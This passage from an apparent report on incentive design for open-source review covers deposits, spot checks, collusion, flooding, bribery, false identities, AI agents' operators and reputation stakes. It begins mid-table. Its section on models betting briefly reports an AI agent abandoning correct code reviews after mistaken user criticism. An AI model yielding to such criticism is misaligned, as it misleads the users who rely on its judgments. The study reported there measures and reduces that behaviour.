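| Six leading models (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six and five weaker open models (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

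Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than two independent ones. On one test, the majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges was right 72% of the time, while that of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Weaker models add independence by making different mistakes, but they also make more mistakes. On the same questions, the majority vote of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group of eleven.

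Peer prediction rewards shared errors. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.31 points, compared with 0.20 if their errors were independent. A rater who relies on AI can therefore earn about 50% more, without being more accurate, by using a model that makes the same mistakes as other raters.

### How many expert checks this could save

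Two $10 ratings of every contribution would cost the project $2,000 a week, compared with $5,000 for expert review of everything. The project's reviewers could read the contributions on which the raters disagree and use any remaining time for random checks.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions on which raters disagree | 18 | 8 |
| Contributions on which both are wrong | 1 | 6 |
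| Random checks with the remaining time | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong verdicts that remain | About 1 | About 5 |

When raters are independent, 20 expert reviews are nearly as useful as 100. Correlated raters appear more reliable because they disagree less, but the project ends up with five times as many wrong verdicts.

The table also assumes that raters read carefully. The flat reward can give them a reason to do so, even if they coordinate. If raters all copy the same signal and never disagree, all 20 expert reviews become random checks, just enough to make careful reading worthwhile in the earlier example. Peer prediction would need 28 such checks.

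The simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that peer prediction could replace checks on about half of all contributions if raters are people who work independently and have no low-effort signal to copy. If raters can copy a signal or use similar AI models, a project should not count on peer prediction to replace any checks. Kohli cites a related limit on using one AI model to measure another's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at most halve the number of expert-checked examples needed.

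Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. In one test, they used 100 human-labelled examples for each new setting. The reviewers in the running example would need five weeks to produce that many, and would probably have to repeat the work when raters switched to new models.

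## Attacks: hiding behind small stakes, flooding and collusion

Stakes work as calculated when submitters, challengers and adjudicators are separate people who dislike losing money. An attacker may hold several of these roles under different names, or may willingly lose a stake because they value the damage more than the money.

### Calling a dangerous change minor

A project can save review time by applying looser rules to minor contributions, but it may have to rely on submitters to say which contributions are minor. Suppose the project in the running example reviews every major code change but only one in five of those declared minor, and asks for a $400 stake on every change declared minor. By the spot-check condition, this deters anyone who would gain up to $100 from a hidden flaw. But someone who would gain $10,000 from one can declare the change minor, get it through four times in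 five, and gain $7,920 on average.

Reading more of the minor changes doesn't solve this, because a $400 stake won't deter an attacker who could gain $10,000 unless the project reads almost all of those changes. A heavy fine for false declarations doesn't help either, because the project can take only money it already holds.

A better defence is to base the stake on the damage a contribution could do. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* recommends a larger bond when an answer could move a lot of money. A software project could sort changes automatically by the files they touch and the permissions they need, so contributors couldn't label a change to the login code as minor. But the software that builds the program may run the contents of files that look harmless. The minor category is therefore safe only for changes that can't do much harm whatever they contain, such as translations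 that the program always treats as plain text.

Deposits that rise with declared severity would cause a similar problem for bug reports. Curl can ask people to report lesser vulnerabilities in public because reporters almost never understate a problem. Requiring a larger deposit for severe reports would give some reporters a reason to understate the severity.

### Splitting a change into pieces

Suppose a project requires a $100 stake on changes of up to 50 lines and $1,900 on longer ones. A submitter could then lower the stake on a 200-line change from $1,900 to $400 by splitting it into four 50-line pieces. A stake of $9.50 per line would total $1,900 whether or not the change was split.

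*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) proves a matching result for rewards. It studies open contests in which people and AI agents keep improving a shared solution, and each accepted improvement becomes the new starting point. Among rules that base the reward for a step only on the scores before and after it, the only ones that prevent contestants from gaining by splitting or merging steps are those that fix a price curve in advance and pay for the rise along it. At $100 a point, raising the score from 4 to 14 earns $1,000 whether it takes one step or ten. If the organiser adds a $50 bonus for each accepted step, ten steps earn $450 more than one.

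When stakes are proportional to size, splitting a change into four pieces keeps the total stake the same but affects what a reviewer sees. Suppose the project reviews 5% of changes. If a reviewer would recognise any of the four pieces as bad, splitting raises the chance of detection from 5% to about 19%, because reviewing any one piece is enough. But if the first three are harmless and only the fourth completes the flaw, the chance is still 5%, and a submitter who is caught loses $475 instead of $1,900.

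The project could add up each submitter's recent changes and demand the larger stake once the total passes 50 lines, but a submitter can avoid this limit by opening a second account. It is safer to add up all recent changes to the same part of the program, whoever sent them, and to have reviewers read them together. This takes longer, and honest contributors to busy parts of the code may need a large stake for a small change because of what other people sent.

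### Filling the review queue

If the deposit is $100, an attacker can spend $2,000 to use up all 20 of the project's weekly reviews on worthless contributions. The project collects twice what the reviews cost, but it can't buy more hours from its reviewers, so no honest contribution gets read that week.

The attack is profitable if a week without honest reviews is worth more than $2,000 to the attacker. Suppose someone is making $10,000 a week from a flaw, and an honest report of it is waiting in the queue. Only a deposit above $500 would make blocking the queue unprofitable. If the flaw brings in $100,000 a week, the deposit would have to exceed $5,000, which few honest submitters could post.

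These figures apply when the attacker's contributions reach the front of the queue. If reviewers instead pick at random from everything waiting, including 100 honest contributions, an attacker needs 900 fake ones to take 18 of the 20 reviews on average. That requires $90,000 in deposits. But the project can keep a deposit only after a review, so the attacker loses just $1,800 a week, plus about $87 in interest. Random selection therefore stops attackers who can't raise $90,000, but hardly affects the cost for those who can.

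Bitcoin went through a flood of this kind in July 2015. In *Stressing Out*, Baqer, Huang and colleagues conservatively estimated that 385,256 transactions, 23% of the total over ten days, were spam. The average fee for other transactions rose by about half. According to Blockworks' *How Bitcoin survived a DoS attack now worth $24M*, the processing delay rose from about 20 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the attack cost only about $49,000. Bitcoin charged for every transaction, but the charge was too low to stop someone who wanted to disrupt the network.

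Flooding a project with accurate but trivial reports costs even less, because the attacker gets every deposit back. The curl project already receives many such reports from AI tools, without anyone intending harm. With a nonrefundable fee of $50 per report, sending 20 would cost $1,000, but honest submitters would have to pay the fee too.

If the project accepts work by default, an attacker can flood it with challenges. At the $53 challenger's stake calculated earlier, 20 baseless challenges cost $1,060, about half as much as 20 worthless submissions.

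### Prices that rise with the queue

A project can raise the deposit as the queue grows. In the table, it starts at $100 and rises by 10% for each contribution already waiting.

| Fake contributions waiting | Attacker's total deposits | Deposit for the next honest submitter | Average loss for someone 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $10 |
| 20 | $5,727 | $673 | $67 |
| 40 | $44,259 | $4,526 | $453 |

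Blocking the queue for two weeks now costs about $44,000 instead of $4,000. But the attacker may not need to fill every review slot, because the price keeps some honest people away. Someone who is 90% sure of a $1,000 reward would still gain on average by posting $4,526, but they may not have the money.

Ethereum prices transactions this way. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) explains that the system burns a base fee, which rises when blocks of transactions exceed a target size and falls when they are smaller. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) concludes that this should make fees easier to predict, but that no pricing rule is likely to lower the average fee much while capacity is scarce. *StarveSpam* (2025) notes that such charges don't distinguish spammers from honest users, and that well-funded attackers can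 still price honest users out. A rising deposit is easier on honest users than a burned fee, because most of them get the deposit back.

Anyone who influences the length of the queue can influence the price. On Ethereum, the people who assemble blocks could leave them emptier to lower the base fee, hoping to earn larger tips later. Reviewers who keep forfeited deposits would instead have an incentive to raise the price by working slowly.

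Reserving some reviews for proven contributors limits the damage from flooding, whatever the size of the bond. If the project keeps ten of its 20 weekly reviews for contributors with several confirmed reports, a newcomer who floods the queue can block only the other ten. An attack can still keep honest newcomers from getting a review, so the project might let a trusted contributor sponsor a newcomer's urgent report.

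Flooding is especially hard for small projects to deter, because a large enough deposit can be out of proportion to what they protect. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains why its smaller rollup, Nova, kept a list of approved participants when the main one opened to everybody. Nova held about $46 million, so the main rollup's $9.2 million bond would have equalled a fifth of that, while a lower bond would have made delays cheaper to cause. Many software projects may also find a list of trusted contributors more practical than a deposit large enough to deter a determined attacker.

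### Challenging one's own work

Suppose a successful challenger receives a share s of the submitter's stake S. If a submitter of bad work learns that somebody is about to challenge it, they can have a friend file a challenge first. The pair then gets sS back and loses only (1 − s)S. With a stake of $1,900 and a share of 0.9, they lose $190. Lee (2025) warns in *Hollow Victory* that most rollups promise challengers nearly all of the forfeited deposit, so a proposer with a friendly challenger risks very little.

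This weakens deterrence. When the submitter risks $190 instead of $1,900, challengers have to check about 34% of contributions, not 5%, to deter an attack that would gain $100. The honest challenger who spent $50 on a check also earns nothing from it, and so has less reason to check the next contribution.

Burning the rest of the stake, or sending it somewhere the submitter can't reach, sets a minimum loss. The table shows what this costs honest challengers when the stake is $1,900. The last column gives the share of contributions that must be bad for a $50 check to break even, if the honest challenger always files first.

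| Challenger's share | Colluding pair loses | Checks needed to deter a $100 gain | Challenger's reward | Share bad before checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $190 | 34% | $1,710 | 2.9% |
| 50% | $950 | 9.5% | $950 | 5.3% |
| 10% | $1,710 | 5.5% | $190 | 26% |
| 1% | $1,881 | 5.0% | $19 | Never |

Burning about half the stake is a reasonable compromise here. A project that wants colluders to lose the full $1,900 can double the stake to $3,800 and still burn half, which also doubles the honest challenger's reward, but honest submitters then have to put up twice as much.

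The reward for a successful challenge must also stay below the stake. If submitters stake $400 and the project adds its own money to offer challengers $1,000, one person can submit bad work, have a friend challenge it, and share a $600 profit with the friend each time.

Existing systems differ widely in how much they pay challengers. One version of UMA's system withholds half of the losing side's bond, so a proposer who spots an honest challenge can't rush in with their own challenge and recover everything. They would lose $5,000 on a $10,000 bond. Arbitrum gives defenders only 1% of confiscated funds, because an attacker could otherwise profit by posting the honest side's bonds too, and sends the rest to a treasury that its token holders control. Ethereum is stricter still with validators, the people who stake money to help run it. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, it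 pays 1/512 of an offender's balance for including evidence of misconduct. It destroys the money it takes from the offender, and eth2book's *Part 2* explains that the initial penalty is partly meant to make it costly for validators to get themselves penalised on purpose.

Such a small share is enough for Arbitrum because 1% of its bond is about $92,000 and a check costs a few dollars at most. Its users also have their own money to protect. A project that offered 1% of a $1,900 stake would pay $19, which would not attract anyone whose check cost $50.

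*AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, a review by red-swan and michael-oz for the security company OpenZeppelin, suggests two ways to pay Arbitrum's defenders more. One is to pay them more when a dispute causes less delay, since a self-challenge that delays nobody does little harm. The other is to hold the rewards for six months, so that token holders can cancel them if they notice an attack. The second is simpler, but somebody has to decide whether an attack took place, and honest challengers have to wait for their money.

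### Paying more than one challenger

A submitter may be able to recover most of a stake without a friend's help. Lee describes a submitter who can influence which of several disputes finishes first and auctions that position to the challengers. A challenger who finishes second gets nothing, so each will bid almost the whole reward. Suppose the stake is $1,900, the reward is $1,710, and four challengers value first place at random amounts up to $100 below the reward. The submitter receives the second-highest bid, which averages $1,670, and so loses $230 on average. With nine bidders, the average loss falls to $210.

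Lee's condition overstates how readily challengers would join this auction, because it includes the winner's profit but not the chance of losing. With four bidders, the winner's average profit is $20, but each bidder has only a one-in-four chance of winning, so joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than $5. The auction is therefore less of a threat where filing a challenge takes substantial work.

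Lee proposes two defences. The project can hold the reward until the challenge window closes and then divide it by a fixed rule, so finishing first brings no advantage. Or challengers can post a hash of their challenge and reveal the text later, which stops others from copying it or submitting ahead of them. Posting the hash may reveal that somebody has found a fault. Challengers could hide this by posting hashes routinely, including for contributions they don't dispute.

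*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that paying only one challenger causes problems however the system orders the challenges. If the submitter controls the order, a challenger colluding with the submitter always wins. If challengers bid for priority, the bidding uses up the reward and nobody recovers the cost of checking. If a fair draw picks the winner, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers. For example, if ten people each spend $50 on a check, the prize must be at least $500 for them to break even on average.

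They would pay everyone who files a valid challenge an equal share. Suppose ten people file, including four friends of the submitter, and the project wants the colluders to lose at least 70% of the $1,900 stake. The honest challengers recover their $50 each if the project pays out at least 26% of the stake, and the colluders lose enough if it pays out no more than 75%. Reviewers still have to read the contribution only once.

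This result depends on friends making up less than half of the challengers. If accounts are free, the submitter can file under 94 names alongside the six honest people. Each name then receives $14.25 from the 75% of the stake that challengers share, so the honest challengers lose money. The submitter loses about $560 instead of $1,330. Requiring a stake from every challenger doesn't prevent this, because the challenges are valid and challengers get their stakes back. The submitter is certain to lose only the burned quarter, $475, however many names they use.

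Rewarding colluders for informing on each other may not help. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) models validators who agree to sign conflicting records, a punishable offence. If each first deposits enough collateral in a shared contract, following the plan remains their best choice even when the blockchain pays informers. In the running example, a $950 reward would not tempt someone who would lose $1,000 of collateral by informing.

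A challenger who is colluding with the contributor can also lose on purpose. If a contribution becomes final after surviving one challenge, the colluder can allege a fault that isn't there, lose $53, and protect the real fault from review. The verdict should therefore settle only the fault the challenger named. The project can still discourage repeated disputes by requiring new evidence for a second challenge on the same point.

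### Bribed adjudicators

Let W be the attacker's gain from a false verdict, J the stake a juror loses if somebody proves they took a bribe, and q the chance of that. A juror who cares only about money will accept any bribe above qJ. To control a jury of seven, the attacker has to bribe four jurors, so the jury is secure only if 4qJ exceeds W. If W is $10,000 and q is 20%, each juror has to stake more than $12,500 for a job that pays $50.

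Even 20% may be optimistic, because a bad verdict doesn't prove that anyone took a bribe. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) notes that forfeitable deposits protect only against misconduct that leaves proof, such as signing two conflicting records, and not against ignoring another person's messages. *STAKESURE* (2024) restricts its penalties mainly to provable violations for a similar reason. A juror who wrongly rates a bug as minor can claim it was an honest mistake, and people still disagree about whether the Polymarket minerals verdict was an attack.

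Penalties for voting against the majority can make bribery free for an attacker. Suppose jurors gain $50 for voting with the majority and lose $50 for voting against it. The attacker promises $101 to every juror who votes for the false verdict, but only if that verdict loses.

| | False verdict wins | False verdict loses |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for it | Gains $50 | Gains $51 |
| Juror votes against it | Loses $50 | Gains $50 |

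When jurors are paid for voting with the majority, an attacker can promise a larger payment to those who vote for a false verdict if that verdict loses. Voting for the false verdict then pays better whatever the other jurors do. If all the jurors see this, the false verdict wins and the attacker pays nothing. The promise works only if the attacker can check how people voted, so a project should keep votes secret and prevent jurors from proving how they voted. It can also allow an appeal to an expert whose pay doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone.

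An attacker may find it easier to bribe the people who pass messages to the adjudicator. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* studies attackers who pay Ethereum's block producers to leave out a challenger's moves until time runs out. The challenger needs at least $12 million to be sure of getting their moves included against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly the amount the attacker could steal from Arbitrum. A software project can make this attack harder by letting people file challenges in a public log, so that no single person can suppress them.

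### Challenges meant to harass

Proof of Humanity, an online registry of real people, shows how challenges can harm honest submitters. Applicants post a video and a deposit, and anyone can challenge an entry that breaks the rules. Kleros, whose jurors settle the disputes, says that a challenger who wins collects the applicant's deposit minus the cost of arbitration, and one who fails loses their own deposit.

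Some applicants were real people who had made small mistakes. In *About the Proof of Humanity category*, a software developer who entered an address incorrectly risked losing a deposit worth about half a salary where they lived. In *Challenges and removals*, somebody's girlfriend held a sheet of paper the wrong way round in her video, and her deposit was worth a month's rent.

Some members went looking for such mistakes. Nobody could challenge an application until an existing member had vouched for the applicant, so people began vouching for faulty applications to expose them to challenges. A proposal on the voting site Goverland counted 57 members whose vouches had led to more challenges than valid registrations, and 211 challenges in total. The proposal would have let the registry remove any of them who did it again, but not for past cases alone.

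Larger stakes would not have stopped these challengers, because the entries they challenged did break the rules. The penalty was too large for the mistake. The developer suggested warning applicants about small errors first, and paying whoever spotted the errors a small percentage of the deposit. A software project could give submitters a few days to correct a wrong version number, and keep the full deposit only when the reported bug doesn't exist.

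False challenges can also be profitable if adjudicators make mistakes. Suppose a challenger stakes $53 against good work, adjudicators wrongly uphold 10% of such challenges, and each success pays $950. The challenger gains about $47 on average. A stake above $106 removes this profit, but not the motive of a rival who only wants to cause trouble. Ten challenges at $106 cost the rival at most $1,060 and give the submitter a 65% chance of losing a $1,900 stake at least once.

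UMA gives half of a failed challenger's bond to the person they challenged, which at least compensates the target. A project can also hear all the challenges to one contribution together, so the submitter faces one decision instead of several.

A reviewer who keeps forfeited deposits can cheat in a similar way by rejecting valid work. The spot-check condition applies to reviewers too. If a second expert rechecks 5% of rejections, a reviewer who gains $100 from each false rejection must stand to lose $1,900 when the second expert finds one. Burning the deposits, as described earlier, is simpler than rechecking rejections.

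### What still works when accounts are free

A rule resists false identities if splitting the same activity across more accounts changes neither the total charge nor the total payment. A $100 deposit on every contribution passes this test, because ten contributions require $1,000 in deposits whether they come from one account or ten. Quotas, free first submissions and equal shares for challengers fail it.

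Prizes for rank can also reward a participant for using more than one name. Zanolini and Le recalculated the prizes for one track of a real contest for speeding up a defence against quantum computers, using its results and published rules. With no extra work, one participant could have submitted under two names and taken both first and second prize in one period, for $9,600 instead of $6,000. Under Zanolini and Le's own rule, which pays for each step's progress, a second name would have earned nothing.

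Their rule is harder to apply when reviews are unreliable. A useless contribution then passes occasionally, and free accounts give its author unlimited attempts. Under standard assumptions about random errors, Zanolini and Le prove that any scheme that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for useless ones. They tested this on a small language model, where a change that only renamed a variable passed a single noisy measurement in 8 of 20 tries.

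They recommend charging a fee on each attempt equal to what a useless attempt would earn on average by luck. In their simulation, somebody who submitted 100 useless changes made $6,172 on average without a fee and roughly nothing with a fee of $61.78 per attempt. It took about twice that fee to prevent people from splitting real improvements into several lucky attempts. Even at the lower fee, honest participants spent about 12% of their earnings on fees.

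Zanolini and Le prefer a fee to a deposit, partly because an operator can abandon a new identity. That is a good reason not to rely on collecting money later, but a deposit the project already holds is as hard to escape as a fee. A deposit also costs honest submitters less. Suppose reviewers accept 21% of worthless work and reject 21% of good work, and the reward is $1,000. Removing the expected profit from submitting worthless work then takes a $210 fee or a deposit of about $266. An honest submitter with good work pays the whole fee, but loses only $56 of the deposit on average.

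Neither charge works if submitters can make their results less predictable. In the simulation, useless changes with twice the expected random variation still made $10,036 after the fee. The equivalent in human review is a contribution so confusing that the verdict is close to a guess. A project can reduce this risk by rejecting, without a full review, anything the reviewer can't follow.

Free identities also limit what a project can pay for recommendations and credit. Suppose a project asks contributors to name the people whose earlier work helped them, and rewards the people named. Someone with two accounts can name their own second account. Zanolini and Le prove that if the project can't distinguish this from honest credit, the reward can't exceed the penalty for giving false credit plus the penalty for hiding a real debt to earlier work. A larger reward would either make fake credit profitable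 or leave honest people worse off for giving credit. If a false claim forfeits a $40 stake and hiding a real debt costs $30 in expected penalties, the reward can be at most $70.

Checking that each account belongs to a different person helps less than it may seem. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined a network that used such checks to keep out bots. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of its accounts and received about 48% of its rewards. The checks kept out software, but not real people acting on someone else's instructions. If each verified person may send two submissions, an operator who wants to send 100 needs to recruit 50 people, which may cost less than paying 100 deposits.

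## Who can post a stake when the author is an AI

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so when a project keeps the deposit on an agent's bad report, the operator (the person or company running the agent) loses the money. An agent can control a digital wallet, but losing money changes its behaviour only if somebody has trained or instructed it to protect the balance. A stake on AI-written work therefore mainly influences the operator, who can check the agent's output before sending it, switch to a better model or stop submitting.

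Suppose an agent writes 100 bug reports at $1 each. Five are real, and each real one earns $1,000. For another $5 per report, the operator can run a checker that passes 80% of the real reports and 10% of the false ones.

| Operator's choice | Reports sent | Profit without a deposit | Profit with a $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 100 | $4,900 | −$4,600 |
| Check first | 13 or 14 | $3,400 | $2,450 |
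| Give up | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a deposit, the operator earns more by leaving the checking to the project's reviewers. A deposit leads the operator to check first, so the reviewers read about 14 reports instead of 100 and still find four of the five real bugs. If only one report in 100 were real, the operator would lose $790 even after checking, and would have to find a better model or stop submitting reports.

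### Operators who can't pay for the harm

Most people who run AI agents could pay for a wasted $50 review, but a flaw in accepted code can do far more than $50 of damage. The legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that parties who can't fully pay for the harm they are legally liable for have too little reason to be careful, because any harm beyond what they own costs them nothing.

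Suppose a flaw in a code change would do $10,000 of damage, and a $50 test lowers the chance of a flaw from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $100 of damage on average, so it is worth running. An operator with only $1,000 to lose saves $10 on average by running it, so the operator skips it. The test pays for itself only if the operator has at least $5,000 at risk.

Making operators legally liable for what their agents do puts more than the deposit at risk, but somebody has to identify the operator and sue, which isn't worthwhile over a $50 review. A company can also run its agents through a subsidiary that owns very little. A project could instead require every operator to show that they have $5,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements can make people more careful, but can also shut out people with few assets. In the example,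 the $5,000 requirement would exclude a student who tests everything.

Insurance could let that student take part. If the insurer can see whether an operator runs the test, it can charge $100 for tested changes and $200 for untested ones, and the operator will pay $50 for the test to save $100. If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge everyone the same, and a fully insured operator gains nothing by testing. Even a rich operator who used to test might then stop. Shavell likewise finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they can't. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need access to test logs or a reliable record of past contributions.

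### Escrow and staked checks for agents

In an escrow arrangement, a third party or a program holds the money until somebody has checked the work. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for AI agents, can record such checks. Its three registries cover agents' identities, feedback about them and independent validation of their work. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, validators can stake money and rerun a job, or supply a cryptographic proof. The standard defines only how to request and record the checks, and leaves the stakes and penalties to others.

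One participant in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* defended this choice, arguing that a small bond gives too little security without a way to verify work and settle disputes. Another developer there described AgentChain, a system in which the client puts the payment in escrow and the worker posts collateral. Disputes work as in a rollup, so they can show that the worker ran the right program but not that the resulting bug report is true.

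Eco's *What is ERC-8004?* reported that the standard was still a draft in spring 2026, although a growing number of agents had registered identities. Registering an identity puts no money at risk, so these registrations are not evidence that anyone uses staked validation.

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a market in which each AI service has a human maintainer, who posts a refundable stake and updates the service's instructions when rules change. If a client rejects the result of a job with several steps, at least three other services repeat the disputed steps, and only the maintainer of the service at fault loses money. Services aren't penalized for declining tasks they don't understand.

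In tests with a live language model, the market completed 98.3% of tasks, compared with 45.6% for a fixed arrangement of services. The market also chose services by their record and let maintainers correct them, so the difference can't be attributed to the stakes alone. Its payment system has run only on a test network, with 19 transactions.

### Do models answer better when they bet?

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had language models bet or state their confidence, but none clearly shows that risking money or credits makes a model's own answers more accurate.

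In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. They were right 81.5% of the time when they bet play money on their predictions and 79.1% of the time when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Bet size was more informative, with the models right on 168 of their 170 largest bets but only 74% of their smallest. A project could use such bets to decide what to read first. Asking the models for their confidence as a percentage might work as well, but the experiment did not test that.

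Models did bet on their own predictions in Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Let A be the amount by which a model expects its score to beat a benchmark based on the other models, and w its wager. Its expected payout is

wA − vw²,

where v is a constant that makes large wagers expensive. The best wager is A/(2v), so a model that expects twice the advantage should wager twice as much. Whatever the wager, an honest prediction gives the best expected score. The models learned from past payouts how much to wager, and weighting their predictions by the wagers was about as accurate as methods that combine predictions centrally. The wagers therefore showed whose answer to trust, without making the combined answer better than existing methods could.

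Betting can also fail to improve accuracy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave ten copies of a small 2024 model $100 each to trade on the answers to questions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy answering alone was right 70.2%. The copies mostly made the same mistakes, so winnings could not shift much influence to better-informed traders.

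Models can also stake badly. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents betting at bookmakers' odds. They mostly picked the same teams but staked very different amounts, and their returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%. A flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned more money than any of them. Luck can strongly affect results over one tournament, but a project should check whether an agent stakes more on its better work before relying on the size of its stakes.

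A written commitment may be enough without a stake. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had agents list their main claims, the evidence and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. In one set of code reviews, the share of correct work that Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned after mistaken criticism fell from 8.9% to zero. Making the list after reading the complaint helped very little. On tasks without user feedback, checking the least certain claim before submitting improved accuracy and calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches the chance of being right. An operator can do this with some extra computing.

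### Reputation as the stake

People who expect to keep contributing have a reputation to lose, as well as money. Immunefi's daily limit on reports from unproven accounts is a simple reputation requirement, because a bug hunter with a good record has privileges that a new account lacks. If the hunter loses those privileges for bad work, the record works as a stake.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, prove that a large enough loss of future earnings can replace a cash stake. Their model concerns people who run AI computations for pay. Let R be the payment for a job, Q the cost that a worker saves by cheating, and r the chance of a check. A worker who is caught loses the payment, the stake S and future earnings worth L today. Cheating doesn't pay if

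r(R + S + L) ≥ Q.

If a job pays $100, cheating saves the worker $60 and the client checks 5% of jobs, then a worker caught cheating must lose at least $1,200 in payment, future earnings and stake combined for the threat to deter cheating. A worker with $1,100 of future earnings to lose therefore needs no stake, and one with $300 needs a stake of $800.

Shi and colleagues also state a simpler rule, that future losses equal to the saving from cheating ($60 here) are enough to deter it. This contradicts their other condition when checks are rare. A cheater would save $60 and face a 5% chance of losing $160, which is an average loss of $8. In this example, the simpler rule works only if the client checks at least 37.5% of jobs.

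The same reasoning applies to spot checks of contributions. With a 5% review rate and a $100 gain from bad work, a contributor must stand to lose $1,900 if caught. Someone whose good standing is worth $1,500 could post $400, while a newcomer would have to post the full $1,900. But standing is worth no more than the cost of replacing it with a new account, and nothing to someone about to leave. An AI agent's record is also weaker evidence than a person's, because the operator can change the model behind it overnight, so it makes more sense to attach the record to the operator.

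Vouching lets newcomers rely on someone else's reputation. In Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, trusted contributors can vouch for newcomers and "denounce" bad users to block them (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Each project decides who may vouch and what the consequences are. *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (It's FOSS) reports that projects can also combine their lists. That lets a newcomer accepted by one project enter others, but it could also spread one project's mistake to all of them. Vouching is only a stake if the voucher loses something when the newcomer misbehaves.

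### Staking reputation in scientific publishing

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes rules that add this penalty. In its system, MagMell, researchers publish their work before readers assess it. A member who vouches for a newcomer locks up some reputation for a year, and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a false identity or part of a collusion ring. Each member can vouch for about five people a year. Newcomers spend their first six months on probation, when they can stake only small amounts and can't vouch for others. Joining is free, but publishing costs a small amount that depends on length.

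Readers also stake reputation on their assessments, up to a tenth of what they have available. MagMell holds the stake for up to two years, then compares the recognition the paper has received from independent researchers with a forecast made when the reader assessed it. If a reader stakes ten points on praising a paper that later beats its forecast by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the reader gains 1.5 points under Prost's suggested settings. A reader who staked ten points on criticising the same paper would lose 2.25, because Prost wants to penalise unfounded criticism more than unfounded praise. MagMell destroys lost points, so nobody gains from another member's loss.

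Nobody has built MagMell, and Prost's simulations showed a serious weakness. Between 81% and 98% of honest criticisms never led to a gain or loss, because too few people read the criticised papers to settle whether the critic was right. Under the default rules, a criticised paper got 1.4 independent reads on average, compared with 79 for a praised one. Prost suggests that randomly chosen experts examine criticised papers when enough reputation is at stake, but this would again require reviewers, who are scarce.

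### Who gets shut out

Monetary and reputational stakes exclude different people. A deposit shuts out people who can't afford it, and unpaid volunteers earn nothing to offset the deposits they lose. With a $100 deposit on each patch, a volunteer who sends ten patches a year, each with a 90% chance of passing review, would lose $100 a year on average. Stenberg rejected even a refundable charge at curl as too hostile.

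Reputation requirements favour people who already know members. *Traxia*, a proposal for a publishing system for AI agents (Dogah, 2026), reports that sub-Saharan Africa had 14% of the world's population in 2018 but 0.7% of its researchers. The region had a twentieth of the world average number of researchers per person, so a researcher there is likely to know fewer people who could vouch for them. MagMell therefore also lets people earn entry without anyone vouching for them, if researchers in at least two fields recognise their work over six months.

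Starting newcomers with more reputation would help them, but it would also help people escape a bad record by opening a new account. MagMell places a new account at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts in the simulation would still rank higher if they started over. If new accounts started at the median, about half would.

### Waivers, free first reports and sponsors

The table compares ways to help a newcomer who can't afford a $100 deposit. Each report costs $1 to produce and earns $1,000 if it is real. The last two columns show the sender's average gain.

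| Rule | Newcomer pays upfront | Report with a 90% chance | Report with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deposit | $100 | $889 | −$90 |
| Deposit reduced to $5 | $5 | $898.50 | $4.05 |
| First report free | $0 | $899 | $9 |
| Sponsor posts $100 for a tenth of the reward | $0 | $809 | −$90 if the sender is also the sponsor |

Both the reduced deposit and the free first report make it profitable again to send reports that are almost certainly wrong. An operator can use a new account for each free report, or recruit people who qualify for the reduction. Checking incomes would make this harder, but it would take staff time and require applicants to hand over private documents.

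A project can instead limit the total number of free reports. Zhao's market does something similar by reserving 3–10% of its choices for services with little history. If the project in the running example reserves four of its 20 weekly reviews for newcomers chosen at random, abuse can waste at most $200 worth of review a week. But if ten honest newcomers compete with 390 fake ones, each has only a 1% chance of a review that week.

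MagMell has a similar allowance for critics. Members in the lower half of the reputation ranking could make two criticisms a year with limited losses, so that criticism isn't reserved for established researchers. Prost acknowledges that false identities or coordinated critics could exploit this. Someone with 100 low-ranked accounts would get 200 protected criticisms a year.

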